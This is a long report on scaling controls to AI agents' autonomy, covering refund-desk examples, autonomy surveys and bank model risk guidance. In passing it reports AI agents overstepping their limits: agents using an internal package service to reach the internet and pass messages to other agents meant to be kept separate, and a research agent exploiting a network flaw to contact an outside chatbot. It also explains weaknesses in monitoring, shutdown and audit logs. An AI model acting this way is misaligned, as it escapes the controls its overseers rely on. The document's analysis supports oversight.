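| Named approver | Policy: HR advisors at Microsoft finish the replies | Policy: engineers at Microsoft review code changes | Policy: MSD's technology architects review agents at the highest levels |
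| Record of approval | Policy: Microsoft registers outside applications and records why it accepts the remaining risk | Policy: same | Policy: same |
| Agent identity | – | Guidance: Copilot Cowork acts within its user's permissions | Policy: OpenAI uses agent identity for agents that run continuously |
| Least access | Policy: Microsoft restricts access to HR data | Policy: OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox | Policy: same, with Auto-Review of requests to leave it |
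| Spending limits | – | Guidance: OpenAI advises human oversight of large payments | Guidance: Safin and Balta suggest a payment tool that rejects amounts above a limit |
| Logs and monitoring | Policy: the HR team at Microsoft tracks use and performance | Policy: OpenAI monitors all internal tool use, 日本時事新聞 reports | Policy: same, and Microsoft tracks its web agent's errors |
| Rollback | – | Guidance: OpenAI advises developers to rate whether each action is reversible | Policy: Microsoft can reverse changes to its web agent |
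| Shutdown | Policy: Microsoft requires a way to halt outside applications | Policy: same | Policy: same, and OpenAI can halt research models centrally |

The row on spending limits is the only one without a company policy. The agents in these documents mostly write code, answer questions and handle messages, so their owners may have had little reason to limit spending. A retailer whose agent pays refunds can't copy spending limits from Microsoft's or OpenAI's policies.

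Two other rows offer less control than they seem to. Microsoft's registry records the decision to use an application, but not who approved each refund. Its rollback reverses a change to the web agent, but not the effects of a wrong price that a customer has already seen. Similarly, restoring last week's version of the refund agent would not recover the money it had paid out.

### How software can enforce a tier

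A written rule that clerks must approve large refunds works only if everyone follows it. Software can enforce approval by pausing the agent until someone agrees. Copilot Cowork does this before every action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. That exception is convenient, but it can turn reviewed use into automated use. If the retailer's agent had the same rule and a manager told it to refund everyone who bought the recalled space heater, that one instruction would approve perhaps 3,000 refunds before the agent had identified the customers.

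An employee who can turn off an agent's requests for approval can change the tier, so administrators need to be able to lock the setting. With Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a firm can write rules for which agents may use which tools, data and actions, and under what conditions. The rules can require a person's approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, and administrators can block an agent altogether. A firm that wanted all its employees to use automatic review in Codex would have to remove full access from the settings they can choose.

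An agent's credentials, meaning the account and keys it uses to enter other systems, determine what it can access. Copilot Cowork borrows its user's permissions, so it can't open anything that the user couldn't, but most employees have access to far more than any one task requires. Administrators can instead give an agent its own identity, through a product such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and grant it only the access it needs. They can then cancel that access without locking out an employee, and the logs can separate the agent's actions from the employee's. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI favors several specialized agents over one with full access, to contain the damage from a wrong decision, and regards an off switch as the last line of defense.

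Narrow permissions can still let an agent do more than anyone intended. In OpenAI's July incident, agents could write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for other agents that the company had meant to keep separate. The retailer could make a similar mistake by letting its complaints agent write notes on an order. If the payment agent reads those notes, the complaints agent can influence payments without access to the payment system.

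Transaction limits cap the size, number or total value of an agent's actions. Like Safin and Balta's tool fencing, they work best when enforced outside the agent. OpenAI applies this principle to shutdown. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. Similarly, a payment system should block a refund when it can't check the limit.

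People may take a long time to decide to stop an agent, even if they can shut it off quickly. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but another 2.5 hours passed before OpenAI stopped the work. For an agent that makes payments, the retailer might prefer that an alert pause the agent automatically and a person decide whether to restart it.

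Logs can also have gaps. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the standard audit log. Microsoft had a second logging system that did record the activity. The company searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the fault. A firm with only the standard log would have had no record to search. Before the agent goes live, it is worth running a few test actions and checking that they appear in the log.

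### A refund that goes back to a clerk

Suppose the retailer's agent may pay refunds of up to 50 dollars by itself, and a customer wants 180 dollars back for a broken coffee machine. The agent has its own account, which can read orders and request refunds but cannot change anyone's bank details. It finds the order, decides that the machine qualifies, and requests the payment. The payment system detects that the amount is over the limit, holds the money, and opens a case for a clerk.

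A failed limit check sends this case back to a person. The agent doesn't have to detect that it needs help, which is useful because an agent that has misread the returns policy may still report high confidence. The retailer can add other triggers, such as a customer disputing a refusal or a message that seems to contain instructions for the AI. Copilot Cowork also flags such suspected instructions to its user. These added triggers depend on software interpreting text, so they are less reliable than the limit check, which compares two numbers.

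The clerk reviews the customer's message, the order, the relevant policy clause and the proposed amount before approving the refund. The system records the clerk's name, the time and the exact refund amount. If the agent then changes the amount to 280 dollars, the approval no longer applies and the case returns to the clerk. If no clerk responds, the refund is not paid.

An agent could get around the limit by accident, for example by paying the 180 dollars as three refunds of 50 and one of 30, none of which would reach a clerk. The retailer therefore needs a limit for each order as well as for each payment.

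The policy might also cap the total refunds an agent can pay in a day. If the agent normally pays 1,000 refunds a day averaging 25 dollars each, or 25,000 dollars in total, a cap of 30,000 dollars would stop it if it suddenly started refunding everyone. When the agent reached the cap, the payment system would suspend its account and send all further requests to clerks. The whole desk would then return to reviewed use until someone had found the cause.

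The daily cap would not catch the slower fault from the earlier example, in which 2% of refunds were 40 dollars too high, because it adds only 800 dollars a day, well within the cap. A random sample of paid refunds would reveal the fault.

The retailer could instead have an automatic reviewer check every refund, as OpenAI does for Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. If it caught 90.3% of the 20 wrong refunds each day, about two would get through, and the daily loss would fall from $800 to about $78. But OpenAI measured that rate on synthetic cases involving very different mistakes. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might misread the returns policy in the same way and approve all 20.

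### Sorting by sensitivity and sorting by autonomy

Of the eight companies covered here, four (Microsoft, Dayos, Tencent and the recruitment software company X0PA) start with how much harm a use or an action could do. Two, ExxonMobil and MSD, sort AI systems into numbered levels based largely on what the system may do by itself. OpenAI's rules depend mainly on a model's stage of development, and Stability Solutions' depend mainly on who can talk to the agent. These eight are weak evidence about firms in general, because all of them chose to describe their practices and five did so in the same collection from Singapore's IMDA.

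A policy based on sensitivity handles the CV-ranking tool and the spam filter better than autonomy scales, which tend to misplace both. Microsoft's criteria would require a review of the CV-ranking tool, because it affects people's opportunities in life, and would probably exempt the spam filter.

When an AI agent is risky, reviewers can lower its autonomy level, as ExxonMobil does. A hiring tool's sensitivity comes from how much hiring matters to applicants, which reviewers can't change. They can only add controls, and the sensitivity rating doesn't specify which ones.

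Removing the clerks from the refund desk would probably not trigger a review under Microsoft's three criteria, because an ordinary refund is unlikely to meet any of them. Microsoft also reviews products because they are agentic, which might catch the change. A retailer that copied only the written criteria would also need to ask whether a person approves each refund, and to ask again whenever the answer might have changed.

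## How much autonomy do firms allow AI at work?

Most firms with AI agents use them to advise people. In the two most informative surveys, between a quarter and a half of respondents also let AI do a narrow job without a person approving each case. In finance, the sector with the best data, very few firms give an agent broad freedom. The surveys use their own categories rather than assistive, reviewed and automated use, so it is hard to be more precise.

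### Agents in UK finance

The figures least affected by marketing come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, including its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

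Firms could report more than one kind of agent, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The last column translates the regulators' categories.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | Assistive |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | Automated, if nobody approves each action |
| Act with "conditional autonomy", needing approval for certain actions | 22% | Reviewed for those actions, automated for the rest |
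| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Automated |

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that only 2% of firms gave their agents a high degree of autonomy. That figure makes automated use sound rarer than it is. A bank with an agent that pays any refund under 50 dollars would probably describe it as acting within set rules, and so would be counted among the 46% of firms that gave that answer. If most firms read the options that way, nearly half had some automated use.

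Firms mostly did not let AI deal with customers or handle their money. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year.

These descriptions come from the firms themselves, and 91 of the 196 did not complete the full survey. Those that did may well have more agents, or better records of them, than the rest.

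The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted uses of AI instead of firms, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Across the 118 firms that responded in 2024, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the uses counted were not agents or even language models. Gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees into one prediction, accounted for 32%, while foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, accounted for 17%.

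Counting uses rather than firms also gives big banks more weight. The median firm had nine uses, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. If a bank runs 50 AI systems and one is fully autonomous, that is 2% of its uses, but in the 2026 survey the bank could count as a firm with a broadly autonomous agent.

The 55% figure is also vague. The regulators describe 24% "of those" uses as semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI makes a range of decisions but people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. If "those" refers to the 55%, semi-autonomous uses make up about 13% of all uses. Another 2% were fully autonomous, and the regulators describe a further 2% as automation with dynamic models. That leaves about 38% of uses with an unspecified kind of automation. The chart's caption also refers to percentages of firms, while the text refers to uses.

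### Changes to live software

In a repeated survey, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asks more narrowly whether a firm lets AI agents make changes to "production", the live systems that customers and staff depend on, based on automated test results and without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers of 140 respondents in August 2026.

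| Answer | All 140 respondents | Respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Are building toward it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 2% | About 2% |
| Do not deploy autonomous agents | 16% | – |

VentureBeat's headline figure of 56% combines the 32% who already allow such changes with the 24% who are building toward them. Firms often delay or drop plans, so the 32% is the better estimate of current practice, although it includes firms that allow only one low-risk exception.

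It is also not entirely clear what these firms allow. Plumb writes about agents that deploy code or system changes without approval, which would be automated use by the agent. Machine Learning Times, reposting VentureBeat's account of an earlier wave, says the question was about deploying "agent changes", which could mean new versions of the agent itself. A firm might allow either without the other. For example, a retailer might release a new version of its refund agent based on tests alone but still have a clerk approve every refund.

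The tests that replace human reviewers let some faults through. Among respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a firm with one bad release out of 500 counts the same as a firm with ten out of 20. Nobody knows how many of these faults a human reviewer would have caught.

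### The fall from 75% to 56%

In July, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they allowed unreviewed production changes or were building toward them. That share fell to 56% in August, which looks like a retreat from automation, especially since the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. VentureBeat calls that rise statistically significant.

The samples are small. The consultancy Renascence puts July's at 108 enterprises. Even so, if both had been random samples of firms, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points, and this gap is 19 points.

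But each month's respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not a random sample, and July's group was separate from August's. A significance test can only estimate how much two random samples from the same population are likely to differ, so it can't correct for different kinds of people answering in August. If July's survey attracted more software startups and August's more hospitals, the figure would fall without any firm changing its policy.

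Plumb considers one version of this problem. People with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. Among these buyers, the share allowing or building toward unreviewed changes still fell, from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that the surveyed organizations shifted meaningfully, but grants that the shift may not extend to the whole market. The comparison rules out the mix of buyers as the full explanation, but not differences in industry, size or technical skill. It also rests on roughly 48 buyers in July and 74 in August, before removing those without autonomous agents.

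Judging by other answers, the sample probably changed. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month, which is very fast for corporate software adoption. The share naming human review as the area where their reliability spending would grow most barely moved, from 31% to 30%. If twice as many firms had really decided to keep human approval, at least a few more would probably have planned to pay for it. The headline figure had also been about two-thirds in the earlier wave that Machine Learning Times reposted, so it rose before it fell.

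The August figures give only a rough picture of 140 respondents. VentureBeat could find out whether the drop since July reflects a real change by asking the same firms the same question twice.

### What the products allow

Staufer and colleagues studied products instead of firms. Their index covers the market at the end of 2025 and has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demos, and did not test how the agents behaved. At least one other team member reviewed each entry. The team also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

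Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. On this scale, chat assistants mostly received grades between L1 and L3, because they complete one set of actions and then wait for the next request. Agents that operate a web browser reached L4 or L5. Platforms for business workflows typically received L1 or L2 while someone is building an agent and L3 to L5 once it is running.

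This gap comes from how people use the platforms. When a manager at the retailer builds a refund agent, she chooses what starts it, what it may do and where it must stop. The platform's AI may help, but the manager can check every step. Once the agent is live, a customer's email starts it, possibly at night when no user is present to consult. A person approves the refund only if the manager built an approval step into the workflow and a clerk is on duty. Staufer and colleagues found six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, whose agents can run without any human involvement during the task.

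HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent on its Breeze platform. But agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval, so Staufer and colleagues grade them L5 in operation. Breeze agents work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits their reach. Breeze is one of four products that act autonomously and have no documented way for a user to stop them. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A retailer on such a platform might have to shut down the agent that answers delivery questions to stop another that is paying wrong refunds.

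The grades are upper limits, because Staufer and colleagues coded the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up. A cautious customer may leave every approval switched on. The index also excludes agents that firms build for their own use and agents made for a single field such as law. It is good evidence that a firm can buy automated use off the shelf, but it does not show how many firms do.

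### Why the figures conflict

Survey figures on autonomous AI at work can vary widely with the question asked. In a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, 98% of enterprise leaders said they would let agents change production systems autonomously under specific conditions, and only 2% said that no safeguards would ever be enough (RCPmag, 2026). When VentureBeat asked a similar question, 35% of respondents ruled out such autonomy for the foreseeable future. A manager could consistently give both answers, since adequate safeguards might exist in principle but not at the manager's own firm.

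Few business leaders fully trust AI agents with essential work. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, in a study sponsored by AWS and the automation company Workato. According to Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes. A second Fortune article (2025) reports that 6% fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish. The retailer could let its agent pay a thousand small refunds a day and still reasonably not trust it to that degree.

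Even surveys that ask about current practice are hard to compare, because they may mean different things by "autonomous". The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey that gave agents broad autonomy. If the Alliance's respondents counted any action without approval as autonomy, the fairer comparison is with the 46% of UK firms whose agents act within set rules. The remaining gap is small enough to come from differences between the samples.

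Estimates of autonomy also depend on what is counted. Suppose the retailer has 20 uses of AI: 15 assistive, four reviewed and one automated (the refund desk). On a normal day, its staff use 600 drafts and summaries, clerks approve 400 proposed actions, and the refund agent makes 1,000 payments by itself. A survey of firms would count the retailer as one that allows automated use. A survey of uses would put the automated share at 5%, and a count of outputs and actions would put it at 50%. An index of products might grade its helpdesk software L5 whatever settings the retailer had chosen. Anthropic's data on its coding tool use another unit, the working session, which gives the most weight to the heaviest users.

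Even a single use can be hard to classify. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents that help prepare credit memos at DBS Bank, where people are responsible for the final analysis. If the agents pass work to one another without approval, someone counting agents might record dozens of autonomous ones, while someone counting decisions would record one assistive use because a person still makes the judgment about the loan. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

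The most useful measure for matching controls to autonomy would be the number of actions that took effect without a person's approval, together with the money or the number of customers involved. The retailer could get this from its payment records by separating refunds that carry a clerk's name from those that don't. Surveys rarely include questions about these numbers, and managers answering them would seldom have the figures to hand.

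## How do banks scale the controls on their models?

Large banks have a better starting point than most firms for counting the decisions their AI makes, because they usually keep an inventory of the models they rely on. The inventory is part of model risk management, which is how banks list, test, approve and monitor their quantitative models. Banks sort these models into tiers, with stricter treatment for those whose errors could do more harm. This system is much older than AI agents. US bank examiners had guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, and two US regulators issued guidance for bank models in general in 2011.

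### A model that advises a loan officer

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to help choose credit card limits (the figures are invented). For each applicant, the model estimates p, the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The bank expects to lose 80% of the limit when a customer defaults, and it accepts an average loss of 100 dollars per customer. The recommended limit is therefore

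limit = 100 / (0.8 × p)

An applicant with an estimated default probability of 2.5% gets a recommended limit of 5,000 dollars. If the true probability is 5%, the bank loses an average of 200 dollars per such customer, twice what it planned for. For now, a loan officer reads the application and the recommendation and then sets the limit, so the model's role is assistive.

The bank first decides whether the credit-limit tool counts as a model. The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The tool qualifies because it estimates a probability, but a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts would not qualify.

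The tool then goes into the inventory. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists what each entry should contain. The bank records who owns, built, reviewed and approved the model, what data it uses, what its limitations are, when the next review is due, and which uses the bank has approved. This tool's only approved use is recommending limits to loan officers. The entry should also list the model's dependencies. If a fraud model uses the same income data, one faulty data feed could make both models wrong.

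The bank then rates the model's materiality, meaning how much harm an error could do. In the US guidance, materiality combines exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio, with the importance of the model's purpose. With 120,000 cardholders and an average limit of 5,000 dollars, this model affects 600 million dollars of credit, so the bank would probably rate it as material. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

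Validation is a critical test of the model by people independent of those who built it. The validators examine the model's assumptions and data, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 customers a default probability of 2.5%, about 250 of them should default within the year. If 500 do, the model has underestimated the risk by half. The 2011 US guidance called this scrutiny "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve says depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the card, and no influence if the head of card lending can ignore them.

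A manager or committee then approves the model, often with restrictions on its use. The bank might allow it only for new customers, because the validators had no data on how existing customers behave when their limits rise. Under E-23, the model's risk rating determines how senior the approver must be. US guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete if it tells the people involved about the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

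After launch, the bank monitors default rates, changes in the mix of applicants, and how often loan officers override the recommended limit. Validators review the model again on a schedule, or sooner if its performance falls or its developers change it. OSFI lists excessive overrides as one reason to retire a model. It also advises banks to keep the retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

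### The same model setting limits by itself

A year later, the bank stops asking loan officers to decide. The card system calculates each limit and puts it on the customer's account, which makes this automated use.

The formula hasn't changed, so the bank still has the same model. The software that writes the limit to the account is probably not a model under US guidance, which excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. But this software makes the use automated, and a validator could approve the estimate of p without ever checking whether the card system wrongly adds a zero to the limit. E-23 partly covers this gap by including tests of how the model works in the live environment.

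The bank has to add the new approved use to the inventory and review the existing controls. US guidance recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, and under E-23 a bank should review the risk rating when a model's use changes materially. Both reviews depend on the card business reporting the change. The developers may see no reason to report it, since they haven't changed the model.

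Validators also have to be careful with first-year results, because those reflect the loan officers' corrections as well as the model's errors. Suppose the model underestimates by half the default risk of 4,000 newly self-employed customers, and recommends a credit limit of 5,000 dollars for each when the correct limit is 2,500. If loan officers correct half of those limits, the bank's extra loss is 200,000 dollars instead of 400,000. A validator who looked only at the first year's losses would underestimate what the model would lose alone. It is better to calculate the losses that would have followed if the officers had accepted every recommendation.

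Software has to enforce the limits on use. A bank could tell a loan officer to ignore the model for existing customers, but now the card system has to detect those customers and send them to a person. It should also send a person any application with missing data or an unusually high recommended limit. An officer would have noticed an income entered as 900,000 dollars instead of 90,000.

The bank needs monitoring to replace the officers' overrides, which were the fastest sign of a problem. Defaults take months to appear, and by then the model may have set thousands of wrong limits. The bank could watch for missed first payments and ask officers to set limits for a random 1% of applicants without seeing the model's recommendation. OSFI also expects a contingency plan in case a model fails. If that plan is to return the work to loan officers, the bank must keep enough officers who still know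 how to do it.

Decisions can also be harder to explain when a model makes them. An officer who sets a credit limit can usually tell the customer why. When a model sets it, the bank has to get the reason from the model, which may be difficult even if the model predicts defaults well. OSFI accepts that the need for explanation may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and potential effect on customers.

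### How autonomy enters the rating

Of the American, British and Canadian guidance on model risk management, only Canada's Guideline E-23 lists autonomy as a factor in a model's risk rating. Its qualitative factors include "model complexity or level of autonomy", business purpose, the reliability of the data and the effect on customers. OSFI, the Canadian regulator, does not define autonomy. The term could mean that the model decides without a person or that it updates its own parameters, and OSFI mentions both as challenges for monitoring.

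Under the US guidance on model risk management, autonomy can affect the rating only indirectly, through how far the bank relies on the model. The Federal Reserve defines exposure as the significance of a model's output to business decisions. The output is one consideration among several when an officer sets the limit, but it becomes the decision when the card system applies it directly. A careful assessor would therefore raise the exposure rating. An assessor who measured exposure by portfolio size, the example in the guidance, would get 600 million dollars in both cases and leave the rating unchanged.

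British guidance has a similar gap. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, sorts models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality includes how many customers the model affects and how important it is in informing decisions. Complexity includes how often and how extensively the bank uses the model and, where necessary, how easily people can understand it. An assessor could consider the loan officer's departure under several of these factors, but none requires it.

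Scoring autonomy as a separate factor can change a model's tier. Suppose a bank scores exposure, purpose and complexity from 1 to 3 each and puts any model with a total of 9 or more in its top tier. The credit-limit model scores 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 7, whether or not an officer sets the limit. If the bank adds an autonomy score, with 1 for advice and 3 for automatic decisions, the advisory version totals 8 and the automatic version totals 10, so only the automatic version reaches the top tier. Because OSFI doesn't prescribe a formula, a Canadian bank could still give autonomy too little weight to ever change the tier.

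Another difficulty is that British and Canadian banks rate inherent risk, the risk before any controls. If a bank treats the loan officer's decision as a control, it has to ignore the officer when it rates the advisory version of a model, so that version gets the same rating as the automated one. This is cautious, but the rating doesn't change when the bank moves to automated use. Naming autonomy as a factor avoids the problem because the assessor has to consider the officer's role before rating the model.

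When loan officers accept nearly every recommendation, the advisory version of a model becomes almost automatic. Under SS1/23, a bank's model inventory should compare each model's intended use with its actual use, which can help reveal this. Some regulators are also skeptical of relying on a reviewer. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

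Banks mostly apply the same controls more strictly to models with higher ratings. They validate these models more often and more thoroughly, ask someone more senior to approve them, and monitor them more closely. As at the refund desk, removing the person also calls for different controls, which banks don't automatically add when a rating is higher. E-23 tells banks to consider alternative controls for autonomous models and lets them add requirements for particular types of model. A bank could therefore require a cap and a fallback for any model that acts without approval, whatever its materiality.

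### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance together. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new guidance as a "more principles-based approach".

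The 2026 version defines a model more narrowly. The 2011 version covered quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The 2026 version adds that the method must be complex, and it explicitly excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. The credit-limit model is still covered, but a bank could reasonably drop many simple calculators from its inventory.

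The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The guidance is also explicitly optional. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's cover letter discussed how complex a bank's approach must be "to meet supervisory expectations". In 2026, the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They warn in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticize the bank merely for failing to validate its credit-limit model, but could act if that failure amounted to an unsafe practice.

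Finally, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, including the machine-learning methods that many lenders use to predict defaults. For the excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to determine suitable controls. The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems in November. Under that framework, a risk rating may depend on the transfer of agency to the system and the degree of human oversight.

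The exclusion depends on the technology rather than on what the bank uses it for. If the bank replaced its credit-limit model with an AI agent that read applicants' bank statements and chose their limits, the new system would fall outside the guidance, even though the customers and the 600 million dollars of credit would be the same and there would still be no loan officer.

### Arguments over the looser American rules

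The agencies' main argument for flexibility is that the same practice can suit one bank and not another. A bank with 20 simple models gains little from controls built for a bank with thousands. The consultancy KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) links the change to the agencies' wider effort to tailor supervision to a bank's size and complexity. Some banks appear to have applied the old guidance too rigidly. In 2025, the OCC saw a need to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

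Validators' time is also limited. If a team can complete 60 validations a year and the bank has 300 models, treating them all alike means validating each one only once every five years. If 240 of those models are immaterial and the bank only monitors them, the team can validate the other 60 every year. Defining "model" more narrowly and counting more models as immaterial both free up validators' time.

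One reason to leave out generative AI is that its output is harder to test. Validators test the credit-limit model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. When a language model drafts a letter to a customer, no single later event can prove the letter right or wrong, and the same request may produce a different letter tomorrow. Detailed guidance written in April 2026 could have committed banks to tests that were soon obsolete. The agencies instead said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

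One objection is that each bank judges the materiality of its own models. The head of card lending, for example, saves time and money if the credit-limit model gets a low rating. When examiners could enforce the guidance through criticism, that manager had to consider how the rating would look to an outsider. The manager now has less reason to do so, although the bank's own validators and auditors can still object.

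The promise of no criticism also affects the early steps most, because a missing inventory entry or a late validation doesn't lose money by itself and so may be hard to call unsafe. By the time the credit-limit model has caused losses large enough to justify action, it may have been setting limits for a year. Criticizing the late validation would have been an easy way to prevent those losses.

The size threshold raises a similar problem for customers. A bank with $10 billion in assets can buy the same credit-limit model from a vendor as a bank with $100 billion, and a wrong limit harms a customer just as much at either bank. The threshold makes more sense for protecting the financial system, since the smaller bank's failure would do less damage.

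Flexibility about how to validate a model seems well justified, because a good test of one model may be useless for another. Flexibility about the inventory and the rating is harder to justify, because both take little work and a bank without them can't know which of its models it has chosen not to validate.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have kept a broad definition of a model and made no exception for generative AI. The table compares the three sets of guidance.

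| | United States (SR 26-2) | Britain (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | April 17, 2026 | May 17, 2024 | May 1, 2027 |
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate required capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Any results |
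| Basis of the tiers | Materiality, together with inherent risk | Materiality and complexity | Inherent risk, including materiality |
| Autonomy | Not named as a factor | Not named as a factor | Named as a factor |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | No exclusion | No exclusion |

The row on output matters for language models because a program that reads a loan application and writes "the applicant's income appears unstable" gives no quantitative estimate, so it might not meet the American definition even without the exclusion. Qualitative output counts under SS1/23. The principles cover models used for business decisions regardless of technology, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) page. Canada's definition explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

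SS1/23 also goes further on rule-based software than the American guidance does. If a complex set of rules has a material effect on business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to it, even though it isn't a model. This could cover the software that puts credit limits on accounts, if the bank considers it complex enough.

British regulators require each bank to name a senior manager who is accountable for its whole system of model risk management. The bank's board sets how much model risk it will accept. The owner of the credit-limit model is responsible for keeping it in the correct tier. Validators check that tier independently, which should make it harder for the card business to understate its own model's risk.

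The British principles apply to relatively few firms, however. The Prudential Regulation Authority limited them in *PS6/23* (2023) to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A lender without that permission could let a model set every customer's credit limit and would only be "welcome to consider" the principles. For firms with permission, the principles now cover more. Since April 16, 2026, the day before the American agencies loosened their own guidance, the regulator's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has required these firms to assess how they manage their stress-test models against SS1/23.

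Canadian firms objected to the breadth of OSFI's *Guideline E-23*. In the accompanying letter, the regulator replies that it kept the definition "intentionally broad" and expects firms to adjust their effort to each model's rating. A firm can exempt models with negligible risk from most of the requirements, but it needs a robust process for approving and tracking the exemptions. For a simple calculator, the result is similar to that of the American approach, except that the firm has to review the calculator first.

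### How well banks follow the steps

There is much better evidence of what regulators expect than of what banks do. British banks must assess themselves against SS1/23 at least once a year and plan how to fix any shortcomings. Those assessments would show how many models are missing from inventories or overdue for validation, but they go to the bank's board. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not expect to receive them routinely, though it can ask for them.

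The consultancy Broadstone (2024) describes difficulties with the first steps. Business units may struggle to define a model consistently, a broad definition can expand the scope of the work, and one set of tiers is hard to apply to very different models. A consultancy benefits when firms think they need help, but these difficulties are plausible. A bank that gets these steps wrong may leave an important model off its list and fail to validate it, even if it validates the listed models perfectly.

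Canadian firms told OSFI that the proposed 12 months was too short and asked for three years. OSFI gave them nearly 20 months from publication. The requests suggest that many firms had work left to do, but firms often ask regulators for more time however ready they are, and OSFI noted that many had already begun the work.

Validation is probably weakest for models that banks buy. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a third of AI uses in UK finance came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. In their guidance, American regulators accept that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or method, and recommend that banks learn what they can about its design and compare its output with actual outcomes. If the credit-limit model came from a vendor, the bank could still count defaults, but it might not be able to find out why the model had misjudged the self-employed, or whether the vendor's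 next update would do the same.

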